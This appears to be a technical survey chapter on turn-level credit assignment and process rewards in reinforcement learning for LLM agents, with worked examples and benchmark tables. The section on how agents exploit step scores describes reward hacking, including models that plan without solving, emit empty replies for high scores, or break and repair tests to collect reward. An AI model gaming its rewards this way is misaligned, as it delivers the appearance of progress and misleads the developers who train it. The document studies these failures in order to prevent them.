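If a program can check an individual turn, a critic may be unnecessary. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried this in about the smallest case possible, with an agent that makes one Wikipedia search and then answers a trivia question. The agent earns 0.2 for the search if the tool call works and 0.5 more if the result contains an accepted answer. The outcome reward depends on the final answer and the formatting.

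An obvious way to use both rewards is to add them up and run GRPO on the total. But if an attempt finds the right page and then misreads it, the successful search also raises the advantage of the misreading. The researchers' method, MT-GRPO, normalises the two rewards separately across the group, giving $\hat{A}^T$ for the search and $\hat{A}^O$ for the outcome, and combines them by turn:

$$\hat{A}_1 = \hat{A}^T + c\,\hat{A}^O, \qquad \hat{A}_2 = \hat{A}^O$$

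The search turn gets credit for its own result and, weighted by a coefficient $c$, for the answer it led to. The answering turn gets no credit for the search.

With Qwen2.5-7B, MT-GRPO reached 50.1% exact matches, against 33.5% for GRPO on the summed rewards. Their searches found an accepted answer at similar rates, 79% and 74% respectively. Nearly all the gain therefore came from the answering turn, where summing the rewards had made the training signal less clear.

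The model trained by GRPO with only the outcome reward ended at 0%, below the untrained model's 4.7%, and stopped searching. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that agents need feedback on individual turns. But the model also lost most of its formatting score, so training seems to have failed more generally. The comparison with summed rewards is better evidence because both runs in that comparison had the same information.

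The formula depends on knowing which reward belongs to which turn, so someone has to supply a check for each additional turn. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) uses rule-based rewards for individual turns and gives each turn the discounted sum of the rewards that follow. The next section covers where such step scores can come from.

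### Comparing attempts that share a state

Attempts at the same task often pass through the same situation and then do different things. GiGPO, the method of Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, uses these coincidences to compare actions without a critic or step scores. After a group of attempts has finished, it works as follows:

1. It computes one advantage $A^E$ per attempt, as GRPO does.
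2. It looks for environment states that occur more than once, whether in different attempts or within the same one, and collects the actions that the agent took there.
3. It gives each of these actions the discounted return that followed, $R_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$, and subtracts the average return of all the actions collected from that state. This is the step advantage $A^S$, which some versions also divide by the standard deviation.
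4. It trains on the sum $A^E + \omega A^S$, with $\omega = 1$ in the experiments.

Suppose all four attempts at the leap-year bug begin with the same search, which lists the right file and one with a similar name. A, B and C then open the right file and end with returns of 1, 1 and 0, while D opens the wrong file and ends with 0. Ignoring discounting, the average return from this state is 1/2. The average after opening the right file is 2/3, so that action has an advantage of 1/6, and opening the wrong file has an advantage of −1/2.

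Those averages point in the right direction, but the individual scores are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so attempt C's sound choice gets the same score as D's mistake. GRPO would give the same advantages before dividing by the standard deviation. If every attempt passes through a state once, comparing the attempts at that state adds nothing new.

Grouping starts to help when the attempts diverge. Once the right file is open, only A, B and C are comparable, and their average return is 2/3. If all three now reproduce the error, they score +1/3, +1/3 and −2/3. These sum to zero, as they should for a step that all three took. GRPO's scores would sum to +0.5, so the step would be reinforced just for being on the better branch. D's later turns in the wrong file have no counterparts in the other attempts, so their step advantage is zero. Before turn 6, A and C are again in the same state, so comparing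 them isolates the effect of the deletion, with +0.5 for submitting and −0.5 for deleting the check.

Grouping corrects the baseline but doesn't remove the effect of luck in later turns. C's decision to open the right file still scores −0.5 because of a mistake four turns later, and only more attempts through that state can average this out. Even if the baseline were known exactly, it would take about 32 attempts that open the right file to bring the standard error of their average down to half of the 1/6 difference. A trainer can sample more attempts by branching from a saved copy of the state, but this takes extra computation. A good critic with a low $\lambda$ also helps, since its predictions draw on many earlier attempts.

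The discount factor of 0.95 also contributes to the differences in advantage between turns. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent in WebShop clicks the wrong product, goes back, and then buys the right one. Both clicks came from the same page in a successful attempt, but the wrong one came earlier, so it gets a lower discounted return. Discounting also gives B's rereading of the file a lower return than B's next step. It lowers the return for A's run of the existing tests too, because any extra turn delays the reward, whether it was a waste or a sensible check.

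GiGPO's results are strong on tasks where states repeat. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, more than 65% of states occurred more than once. Feng and colleagues allowed 50 steps per attempt in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, GiGPO solved 86.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8% for GRPO, and 67.4% of WebShop tasks, compared with 56.8%. The extra calculation took about half a second in a six-minute training round.

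Software tasks suit the method much less well, because two agents that fix the same bug with different wording leave different files behind. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that noise or small differences can hide matching states. If no states repeat, every step advantage is zero and the method reduces to GRPO.

ProxMO, by Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. It represents each state by the words in its text, with rare words counting for more, and measures the similarity $\mathrm{sim}_{ij}$ between attempts $i$ and $j$ at the same turn. The baseline is then a weighted average of returns:

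$$B_i = \sum_j w_{ij} R_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}_{ik}/\tau)}$$

With the chosen temperature $\tau = 0.1$, an attempt with similarity 1.0 gets about seven times the weight of one with similarity 0.8. ProxMO beat GiGPO by about five points in ALFWorld at both model sizes, and by 4.8 and 1.7 points in WebShop.

The formula only partly solves the matching problem. The average includes the attempt's own return, and an attempt's similarity to itself is always 1. If seven other attempts each have a similarity of 0.5, the attempt's own return gets about 95% of the weight in the baseline, so subtracting the baseline from that return leaves almost nothing. ProxMO therefore also falls back towards GRPO when states differ. It also compares attempts by turn number, so after one detour, an attempt's turns no longer line up with those of the others.

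A second change in ProxMO gives more weight to successes on hard tasks and less to failures on easy ones. With the published settings, it alters an advantage by at most 2.3%. Fang and colleagues report that removing it lowers scores in every category of ALFWorld task. This is surprising for such a small adjustment and may partly reflect differences between training runs.

### Turn and token values together

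Some tokens matter more than others within a response. In attempt C's last turn, the words that name the line to delete did the damage, while the rest of the tool call was routine. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train a critic with two outputs, one that predicts the return before each response and one that predicts it before each token. They run generalized advantage estimation separately on both sequences and combine the results:

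$$A_{t,j} = A_t^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\left(A_{t,j}^{\text{tok}} - \overline{A_t^{\text{tok}}}\right)$$

Here $j$ indexes the tokens in turn $t$, and the bar marks the average over them. Because this average is subtracted, the token part can only shift credit within a response, and the turn part alone determines how much credit the response gets overall. In WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this rule reached 72.8% success, while adding the two advantages directly reached 55.0%.

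VETTA had the highest success rate on all four benchmarks. Its lead over the best alternative was about six points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld and WebShop, but only about one point with the 7-billion-parameter model. The error bars come from sampling one trained model three times, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs. One pair of results suggests this variation could be large. Training the policy on turn advantages alone gave 68.0% with a critic that learned only turn values, and 59.8% with one that also learned token values.

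The critic kept only the first two of the original model's 28 layers. In ALFWorld, this cut the time spent on the critic from 152 to 20 seconds per training step, and success rates rose. If this holds elsewhere, much of the overhead that led developers to drop the critic may have been avoidable.

Chen and colleagues also independently tested the older methods on new tasks. In a visual version of Sokoban with a sparse reward, Turn-PPO solved 78.1% of puzzles, GiGPO 63.8%, token-level PPO 35.4% and GRPO 28.7%. With a denser reward, Turn-PPO barely changed, at 78.7%, but GiGPO fell to 47.7%, below GRPO's 60.9%. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, Turn-PPO reached 50.7%, and the other three scored between 38% and 41%. Of the older methods, a critic over turns therefore has the most consistent support, although token-level PPO did slightly better than Turn-PPO in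 WebShop at 1.5 billion parameters.

### Larger models and longer tasks

| Method | Task | Model size | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArCHer | Twenty Questions | 0.1B | token-level PPO | similar return from about 1% of the samples |
| Turn-PPO | WebShop | 1.7B and 3B | token-level PPO | average reward higher by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Turn-PPO | Sokoban | 3B; 7B | token-level PPO | average reward 1.93 → 2.29; 2.90 → 3.74 |
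| MT-GRPO | trivia with one search | 7B | GRPO on summed rewards | 33.5% → 50.1% |
| GiGPO | ALFWorld | 1.5B; 7B | GRPO | 72.8% → 86.1%; 77.6% → 90.2% |
| GiGPO | WebShop | 1.5B; 7B | GRPO | 56.8% → 67.4%; 66.1% → 75.2% |
| ProxMO | ALFWorld | 1.5B; 7B | GiGPO | 85.2% → 90.6%; 89.5% → 94.5% |
| ProxMO | WebShop | 1.5B; 7B | GiGPO | 62.3% → 67.1%; 74.8% → 76.5% |
| VETTA | ALFWorld | 1.5B; 7B | best other method | 86.1% → 91.9%; 94.3% → 95.5% |
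| VETTA | WebShop | 1.5B; 7B | best other method | 67.4% → 73.8%; 75.2% → 76.0% |

Every result in the table comes from a model with at most 7 billion parameters, and most come from ALFWorld or WebShop, where a typical attempt takes 5 to 20 turns according to Zhang's survey. Both are small environments where the same rooms and pages recur, which makes it easier to match states and to train a critic. In the multi-turn programming task of Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, PPO and GiGPO finished within a point of GRPO.

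Self-Credit, which Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, developed at Meta, is for search tasks that outgrow the model's context. When the context fills up, the agent writes a summary to continue from and cites the earlier turns that provided important evidence. After the group has finished, the method matches cited turns across attempts, for example when two searches return mostly the same documents. It then multiplies the attempt's advantage by a weight for each cited turn:

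- In a successful attempt, a cited turn normally gets extra credit. It gets more if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a match, and no extra if a failed attempt also cites one.
- In a failed attempt, a cited turn gets extra blame only if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite a match.

The comparison guards against an agent that cites everything. But the weights are always positive, so they can't turn a negative advantage into a positive one. In the leap-year example, if every attempt cited the file it opened, all four would keep their original advantages for that turn, because successes and failures both opened the right file and only one attempt opened the wrong one.

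On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions that take many searches to answer, Self-Credit beat the next-best training method by 8.5 points with Qwen3-8B and by 5.6 points with Qwen3-32B. These results extend the evidence to a larger model and a harder kind of task. But the test set has only 83 questions, so the lead is about seven questions with the 8B model and fewer than five with the 32B model. Yin and colleagues report leads of 4.9 and 4.7 points on two other sets of research questions.

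None of these results shows that turn-level credit helps on episodes of 100 turns or more. Mehta and colleagues achieved the clearest improvement so far at that length on DeepSWE, using a single advantage per attempt.

ROME, an open-source agent for software and terminal work, uses finer credit on long tasks. Its technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), divides an attempt into *interaction chunks*, each a stretch of exchanges with the environment that works towards one subgoal and ends in a tool call. The training algorithm assigns credit to whole chunks. ROME solved 57.4% of SWE-bench Verified and 24.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Before reinforcement learning on about 2,000 selected tasks, it was trained on about 800 billion tokens of code, reasoning and agent data, then fine-tuned on roughly a million examples. The scores reflect all of this training, so they don't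 measure how much the chunk-level credit contributed.

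## Process rewards for intermediate steps

In Zeng and colleagues' trivia task, a program could judge a search by looking for the answer in the results. Most turns in a long attempt have no such check, because few are simply right or wrong. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentPRM* that an agent that clicks the wrong button can go back, and that an agent that leaves a page to log in has a good reason to move away from its target. Process rewards for agents therefore often start from a score for the situation an attempt has reached.

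### Rewarding the change in a score

Suppose a scorer estimates the chance of success at 0.2 before a four-turn attempt, then at 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9 after each turn. If each turn's reward is the change in the score, the rewards are 0, +0.4, −0.3 and +0.6. They form a telescoping sum, in which each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the final score minus the initial one, or 0.7. An agent gains no reward by adding turns that leave the score unchanged.

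If an agent gets a flat bonus of 0.1 for each test it repairs, it can break a passing test, repair it, and collect 0.1. Doing this 20 times earns 2, twice the reward for finishing the task. If the reward is instead the change in a score that gives 0.1 for each passing test, the agent loses 0.1 when it breaks the test and gains 0.1 when it repairs it, so the loop earns nothing.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a general version of this in 1999. Let $\Phi$, the *potential*, be any fixed function that gives each state a number. For each step from state $s$ to state $s'$, add to the ordinary reward the bonus

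$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

with the same $\gamma$ as in the training objective. The theorem of *potential-based shaping* says that this bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The reason is that the discounted bonuses telescope over an episode:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero once the episode has ended, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no action can affect. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. This also holds for an agent that sees only part of the state, so $\Phi$ may use test results the agent can't see.

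In the example, setting the potential to zero at the end adds a final reward of −0.9, which brings the total bonus to −0.2. An attempt that ended at a potential of 0.5 would also have a total bonus of −0.2. So the bonus gives earlier feedback without changing what the agent should aim for or the objective's time horizon.

Potential-based shaping doesn't change the true advantages either, because $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ both fall by $\Phi(s)$. It helps when estimating advantages from a limited number of attempts. With $\gamma = 1$ and only an outcome reward $R$, the return from turn $t$ onwards becomes $R - \Phi(s_t)$, so the potential works as a baseline, much like a critic's prediction.

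*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) extends the guarantee to process reward models in general, which score each step. This is too broad, because a model that gives points for every valid step does not compute a difference in potential, and an agent can raise its total by writing more steps.

### Trained critics

One way to score an unfinished attempt is to learn from what usually happened next. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, did this in ALFWorld, with at most 30 actions per attempt. The method, also called AgentPRM, repeats three stages:

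1. The current agent makes 10,000 attempts. For each action in each situation, the system averages the returns that followed.
2. A critic learns to predict those averages, which estimate $Q(s,a)$.
3. The agent trains to choose actions that the critic scores highly, with a penalty for drifting far from its previous version.

The outcome reward reaches the agent only through the critic. Over three rounds, the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%.

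The AgentPRM of Xi and colleagues is a different critic, which learns to predict both the chance of success after each action and the change in that chance since the previous action. Its training labels come from generalized advantage estimation on ordinary attempts. The usual alternative, running 16 continuations from every step, used 1.9 times as many tokens in WebShop and 2.8 times as many in a grid-world task. Most of the results concern choosing between candidate actions when the agent is in use, but in a short reinforcement-learning test, training also progressed more steadily with this critic than with the alternatives.

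A critic can judge an agent's steps better if it knows something the agent doesn't. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes a programming task in which the agent gets a vague description of a Python function and has up to ten rounds to question a simulated colleague, who can see the reference code. Ten hidden tests decide the outcome. The critic also sees the reference code, so it can tell whether the agent is asking about a detail that matters.

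This critic learns from pairs of stored attempts at the same task, adjusting its turn scores until the better attempt has the higher total. The agent then writes 16 candidate replies at each turn. The critic ranks them, and training makes the top half more likely and the bottom half less likely.

Llama-3.1-8B reached 40.4% success with this method, compared with 34.4% for a method that learned from pairs of whole attempts without a critic. When the researchers hid the reference code from the critic, success fell to 31.2%, which was worse than using no critic.

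### The probability of the right answer

TRACE, by Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, needs no trained critic. It is for search tasks with a short known answer, and it asks how easily a frozen language model could produce that answer from what the agent has found so far. After a group of attempts has finished, it works as follows:

1. It cuts each attempt at its tool calls. The state $S_k$ is the question plus the first $k$ calls and their results.
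2. A frozen copy of the starting model reads $S_k$ and computes the average log-probability $\bar\ell_k$ of the tokens in the correct answer. This number is zero if the model is certain of the answer and negative otherwise, so $d_k = -\bar\ell_k + 0.1$ measures the remaining gap.
3. The value of the state is $V(S_k) = \log(d_0/d_k)$, which rises as the gap closes.
4. The basic credit for a call is the change in value that it brings, $\delta_k = V(S_{k+1}) - V(S_k) = \log(d_k/d_{k+1})$.
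5. A search may pay off only when the agent opens a result, so each call's credit becomes a weighted average of its own change and the next two, with weights 1, 0.8 and 0.64. The last three calls also get an extra share of the outcome advantage.
6. The method multiplies the result by 0.2 and adds it to GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt.

The logarithm in step 3 makes credit depend on the fraction of the gap that a call closes. If we ignore the small offset, a call that shrinks the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 gets 0.69, while one that shrinks it from 5.1 to 5.0 gets 0.02. With Qwen3-4B, logarithmic credit scored 35.5% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 32.4% for credit from raw changes in log-probability.

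The credits can be informative. In one successful attempt, the agent had to find the earlier name of a software company. Its first five calls made little progress, and then a reworded query returned the answer. That query received a credit of +5.44, and no other turn received more than +1.18.

On the same benchmark, Qwen3-4B scored 7.2% before training, 30.0% after GRPO and 35.6% after TRACE. A model with 30 billion parameters went from 8.4% to 36.4% with GRPO and 42.6% with TRACE. GSPO, which also gives each attempt a single advantage, reached 39.7% with the larger model, 2.9 points below TRACE. GiGPO scored below GRPO at both sizes.

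Most of these comparisons rest on single training runs. Training allowed up to 60 tool calls per attempt, but attempts may usually be shorter. In one evaluation set that Tao and colleagues analysed, 830 attempts contained 3,742 calls, or about 4.5 each. They also doubt that the method would suit code, since a correct patch can span several files and take many forms.

### Milestones in a software task

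Software tasks have another source of step scores, because a program can run the hidden tests before the agent has finished. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, combine these test results with a record of which files the agent has seen. For bug fixing, their method works as follows:

1. It scores navigation. Each file relevant to the fix counts 0.2 once its path appears in a search result and 1 once the agent has seen its contents. The score $\Phi^{\text{navi}}$ is the average over these files. The list of files comes from the dataset's annotations or from the reference fix.
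2. It scores the code. Let $p$ be the share of initially failing tests that now pass, and $b$ the share of initially passing tests that now fail. Then $\Phi^{\text{veri}} = p - 0.5\,b$, with a further 0.1 off if any test has broken.
3. It combines the two as $\Phi = 0.05\,\Phi^{\text{navi}} + 0.2\,\Phi^{\text{veri}}$ and rewards each turn with the change in $\Phi$.
4. It passes 20% of later changes back to earlier turns, shrinking them by a factor of 0.9 per turn, since a good edit depends on having found the right file.
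5. It adds this credit, minus 0.25 for a malformed tool call, to an outcome advantage that compares the attempt with the average of the others in its group.

The system copies every code change into a second sandbox and runs the tests there while the agent continues working. A test run took 7.3 seconds on average, but running the tests in parallel added only about 2 seconds to a whole attempt.

In the leap-year example, suppose attempt C's deletion makes the function accept 29 February in every year, which breaks the test for 2023. C fails while two of the other three attempts succeed, so its outcome advantage is −0.67.

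| Turn of attempt C | Change in potential | Process credit | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds the function | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.63 |
| 2. Opens the right file | +0.04 | +0.06 | −0.61 |
| 3. Reproduces the error | 0 | +0.02 | −0.65 |
| 4. Fixes the bug | +0.20 | +0.18 | −0.49 |
| 5. Runs the existing tests | 0 | −0.02 | −0.69 |
| 6. Deletes the check and submits | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.79 |

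The ranking of the turns is sensible, but training still makes the fix less likely. The milestone credit can make the fix's advantage positive only if most attempts fail. With one success in a group of 16, a failed attempt has an outcome advantage of −0.07, and the fix would end with an advantage of +0.11. If every attempt fails, the milestones are the only information about which turns helped, but the system discards such groups.

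Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,952 bug-fixing tasks and tested it on SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. Each success rate is an average over four attempts per task.

| Training | Verified: success | Verified: turns | Pro: success | Pro: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 80 | 30.8% | 86 |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 114 | 33.9% | 112 |
| GiGPO | 58.4% | 94 | 34.7% | 91 |
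| SWE-TRACE | 60.5% | 117 | 36.6% | 121 |
| SWE-MILE without milestones | 59.4% | 116 | 34.7% | 116 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 82 | 39.3% | 78 |

SWE-MILE provides good evidence that finer credit helps on attempts of around 100 turns, which the smaller tasks in the previous section could not show. Its milestones raised success by more than four points on both sets and cut turns by about 30%. With a larger model writing whole repositories from a specification, SWE-MILE reached 33.1% on NL2Repo-Bench, compared with 28.0% for GRPO.

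The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers evaluated checkpoints every five updates and reported each method's best one, which inflates all the scores. The version without milestones also used a different rule for attempts that passed the tests but ran into a length limit. SWE-MILE gave these attempts a smaller reward the longer they had continued after the fix, while the version without milestones gave them a fixed 0.6. Some of the drop in turns may come from this difference.

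SWE-TRACE, which is unrelated to TRACE, uses models' judgements instead of test milestones. As Cui and colleagues describe it, a language model writes a rubric for each task, other models judge attempts against it, and a process reward model learns from their judgements. Cui and colleagues found no public code, so they built their own version with Qwen3.8-27B as both rubric writer and judge. The original might perform better or worse than their version.

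### Which methods keep the theorem's guarantee

None of these methods meets all the conditions of the shaping theorem, although TRACE and SWE-MILE start from differences in a potential.

| Method | What the agent trains on | Why the theorem doesn't cover it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPRM (Choudhury) | predicted return of each action | the prediction replaces the reward |
| SWEET-RL | the critic's ranking of replies | the ranking replaces the reward |
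| TRACE | outcome advantage plus changes in answer probability | later changes count only in part, and the final value is not set to zero |
| SWE-MILE | outcome advantage plus changes in milestones | the same, plus a format penalty and, for whole repositories, clipping |
| SWE-TRACE | test result plus a rubric score | the score is not a difference in potential |

Another possible justification for the two trained critics is that if a critic's scores matched the true $Q$, shifting the policy towards the actions it scores highly would improve the policy. This guarantee depends entirely on the critic's accuracy.

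TRACE's look-ahead can give positive credit to a harmful turn. With the scores from the start of this section, averaging over three turns changes the rewards from 0, +0.4, −0.3 and +0.6 to about +0.05, +0.22, +0.10 and +0.60. The new rewards no longer add up to the total change, and the third turn gets positive credit even though it halved the chance of success. Without look-ahead, however, a detour such as logging in would be penalized for the immediate loss of progress and get no credit for what it makes possible. On BrowseComp-Plus, TRACE scored 30.0% with step credit turned off, 35.6% with a moderate look-ahead, and 28.9% with the longest look-ahead tested.

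In SWE-MILE, the potential also keeps its value when the attempt ends, so partial repairs earn some reward. Suppose the agent can make a safe edit that repairs nine of ten failing tests, or a rewrite that has a 10% chance of repairing all ten and otherwise repairs none. With an outcome reward of 1 for repairing all ten, the expected reward is 0.1 for the rewrite and 0 for the safe edit. Adding 0.2 times the final test score raises these to 0.12 for the rewrite and 0.18 for the safe edit. The added term has therefore changed the objective, although a user might well prefer the safe edit.

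### How agents exploit step scores

Any score that an agent can raise without doing the task better invites *reward hacking*. In Choudhury's ALFWorld experiment, success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps while the critic's score kept rising. Using an ensemble of critics trained on different parts of the data did not reveal the problem, because all their scores rose together. Retraining the critic on the new agent's attempts helped, which is one reason for the repeated rounds.

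Adding up step scores makes the problem worse. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, describes how a few high-scoring steps can make up for incorrect ones. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, saw this happen in mathematics with a model that scores each step of a solution. Steps that only planned the work scored well, while attempts to carry it out risked a bad score, so the language model learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the average score on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 before training to around 30.

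PURE values a solution by its worst step. Suppose four steps score +0.9, +0.8, −0.6 and +0.7. PURE gives the first three steps a return of −0.6, the lowest of the four scores, and gives the last step zero. Another planning step worth +0.9 would raise the sum of the scores from 1.8 to 2.7, but extra planning can't raise the minimum.

This only delayed the exploitation. At around training step 270, the model began getting high scores with empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." An earlier version had learned to put its whole solution into one step, because its baseline penalised solutions with many steps. Including correct answers for about 10% of the problems kept training stable and gave the best average, 53.3%.

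Rewarding the plain difference in passing tests between turns prevents an agent from gaining reward by breaking code and then repairing it, as Cui and colleagues argue. Their whole-repository version does not prevent this, because it limits each turn's change to between −6 and +3 tests and multiplies it by 0.1. An agent could break nine tests in one turn for −0.6, then repair three in each of the next three turns for a total of +0.9, a net gain of 0.3.

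The training rule partly protects against this loop, because only 20% of later credit reaches earlier turns. If the three repairs come straight after the break, the breaking turn gets a process credit of about −0.45, so training still discourages it. A rule with a longer credit horizon would reward the break. Cui and colleagues do not report that any agent found this loop.

Telescoping also doesn't make the potential itself accurate. In TRACE, the frozen model reads the agent's queries as well as the search results, so an agent might raise its score by listing many possible answers in those queries. It could collect the gain only once, but the gain would still be undeserved. Tao and colleagues did not observe this either.

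### The case for outcome rewards alone

An outcome reward avoids these problems because it scores the result the developer wants, or at least the result the tests can check, without having to define progress along the way. SWE-MILE's navigation score instead favours reading the files that the reference fix changed, which could steer an agent away from a valid repair elsewhere. Removing that score lowered performance by less than two points on either benchmark.

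Outcome rewards also account for much of the improvement in these experiments. On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-4B gained 28.4 points with TRACE and 22.8 with GRPO alone. On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-MILE produced a gain of 10.2 points with milestones and 5.8 without them. In the mathematics experiments, training on outcomes alone reached 48.3%, close to the 49.3% from step scores alone. Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek's researchers listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts in developing R1.

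The main drawback of using only outcome rewards is slower learning. With step scores, Cheng and colleagues reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps, although that figure leaves out the human labels needed to train the scoring model. Outcome rewards can also give bad training signals. In one run that combined both kinds of reward, the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive solutions, and training collapsed within five updates.

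For now, the best results come from keeping the outcome reward as the main signal and adding a small step score based on known answers or real tests. This works only on tasks with such answers or tests. On other tasks, developers must rely on a critic or a judge. Zhang classes their scores as proxies unless someone checks them against the actual results when the agent continues from the same state or takes a different action there.

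## Replaying from a saved state, and resetting between episodes

A critic predicts how an episode would have gone after a different action. If the training system has saved the environment partway through the episode, it can take that action from the *restored state* and observe the result, which helps to assign credit within the episode. A *reset* instead returns the environment to its starting state before the next episode, so that the effects of one episode don't carry over into another.

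### Credit as a difference between two actions

In attempt C, the agent had a correct fix after turn 5 and then deleted the leap-year check. Suppose the system restores the files and the context from before turn 6 and has the agent submit instead. The tests now pass, so compared with submitting, the deletion has a credit of 0 − 1 = −1. In general, the credit of an action $a$ compared with an alternative $a'$ in state $s$ is

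$$\Delta(a, a') = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a']$$

If the alternatives are sampled from the policy, the average of this difference over them is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, the advantage. The credit depends on which alternative is used. For example, the deletion would get zero credit if compared with another edit that also breaks the function.

Zhang shows that running both actions from the restored state gives an unbiased estimate of the difference. The restored state must include everything that affects the rest of the attempt, and both branches must continue under the same policy, turn limit, tests and treatment of randomness.

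Text logs alone may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a hidden coin toss. The recorded text before the action is always the same, the agent takes action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails, and every attempt succeeds. To make this concrete, imagine a shop that tosses a coin to decide which of two versions of a page to show. The agent sees the version and clicks a button that works on it, but the log records only the click and the purchase. Two different worlds would produce the same log:

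| | Button 1 works on | Button 0 works on | Average effect of clicking 1 instead of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | both versions | the tails version only | +1/2 |
| World 2 | the heads version only | both versions | −1/2 |

However long the log is, it can't show which button is better. Someone would have to restore the page and click the other one.

This problem doesn't undermine ordinary policy-gradient training, because the policy chooses its action using only the recorded context and independent random numbers, so the choice can't depend on a hidden coin. It does arise with logs from people, from a model that had more information, or from a harness that records less than the model read.

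Restoring only the conversation can also fail. If the agent's context shows that it installed a package but the new container lacks that package, the branch starts from a situation that never occurred. Even without an external environment, feeding a transcript back into a model may not reproduce its exact internal state. Zhang recommends repeating identical branches to measure how much their results vary.

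### Branching from sandbox snapshots

Testing alternatives at every turn would take a lot of computation. In a 100-turn attempt, about 50 turns remain on average after a restored state, so four continuations at each turn add 100 × 4 × 50 = 20,000 turns, compared with 800 turns for eight ordinary attempts. Four continuations also give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. If that chance is 50%, the standard error is 0.25.

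*Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore branches at only a few turns. Its method, BPO, first runs one attempt to the end and finds the turns where the policy was least certain how to begin its response. It then restores the sandbox at each of these turns, samples other responses and runs each to the end. A response's advantage is its return minus the average return of the other responses from the same state. If three responses at turn 6 of attempt C submit the fix and one deletes the check, the deletion gets an advantage of −1 and each submission gets +1/3.

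Sibling attempts share everything that happened before the branch, so earlier luck can't affect the comparison between them. Suppose an attempt has an even chance of success at the start, but by some later turn half of all attempts have a 90% chance and the other half 10%. The variance of the reward is 0.25 measured from the start and 0.09 measured from that turn, which is 64% lower. He et al. prove that the comparison is unbiased at the branch point and that its variance is never higher than for independent attempts.

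BPO also passes the sibling advantage back to earlier turns, shrinking it by 5% per turn. Removing this step lowered success by 1.8 to 2.4 points, though the theory doesn't explain why it helps. The sibling advantages at a branch point average zero whatever the agent did earlier, so on average they contain no information about the earlier turns.

With Qwen2.5-7B, BPO solved 29.8% of SWE-bench Verified and GRPO solved 24.0%. A snapshot took 1.9 seconds, while a whole attempt took about three minutes. BPO matched GRPO's final score after 47.6 hours of training, compared with 74.1 for GRPO. In WebShop, BPO reached 67.8% and GRPO 62.1%. A version with 13 attempts per task and no useful branching reached only 62.4%, so extra attempts can't explain this gap. The choice of which turns to branch from mattered more, since random branch points gave 64.5% and branching where the policy was most certain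 gave 60.8%. All these attempts were short, with at most 25 tool calls on SWE-bench Verified and 50 steps in WebShop.

SPROUT, Liu and colleagues' system, branches on much longer software tasks. It saves the disk and the agent's context after every turn, storing only the parts of the disk that changed. The harness forbids background processes, so a disk copy doesn't miss anything important in memory. After a failure, the same model reads the test feedback, chooses a turn to return to and writes a new response for that turn. The agent then continues without further help.

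For training, each task had a group of eight attempts, made up of two full attempts and three branches from each. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B this way and compared it with GRPO on the same tasks:

| Training | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 37.2% | 49.4% | – |
| GRPO | 74.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% | 3.77 |
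| SPROUT | 84.3% | 40.7% | 64.0% | 2.28 |

GRPO made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks, so SPROUT's lead over GRPO on those two is larger than its gain over the untrained model. Its gains over the untrained model on all three were 21.6, 3.5 and 14.6 points.

Restoring the state accounts for only part of SPROUT's benefit. In a search experiment without training, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% of DeepSWE in one attempt and 85.8% with SPROUT. It solved 49.6% when SPROUT kept the restored states but not the newly written first response, and 68.1% with four fresh attempts per task.

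SPROUT's branches are also an imperfect measure of credit. The model writes the new response after seeing test feedback, so the response isn't a typical alternative. If both full attempts fail, the first successful branch gets an advantage of +1 for all its turns, including those from before the branch point.

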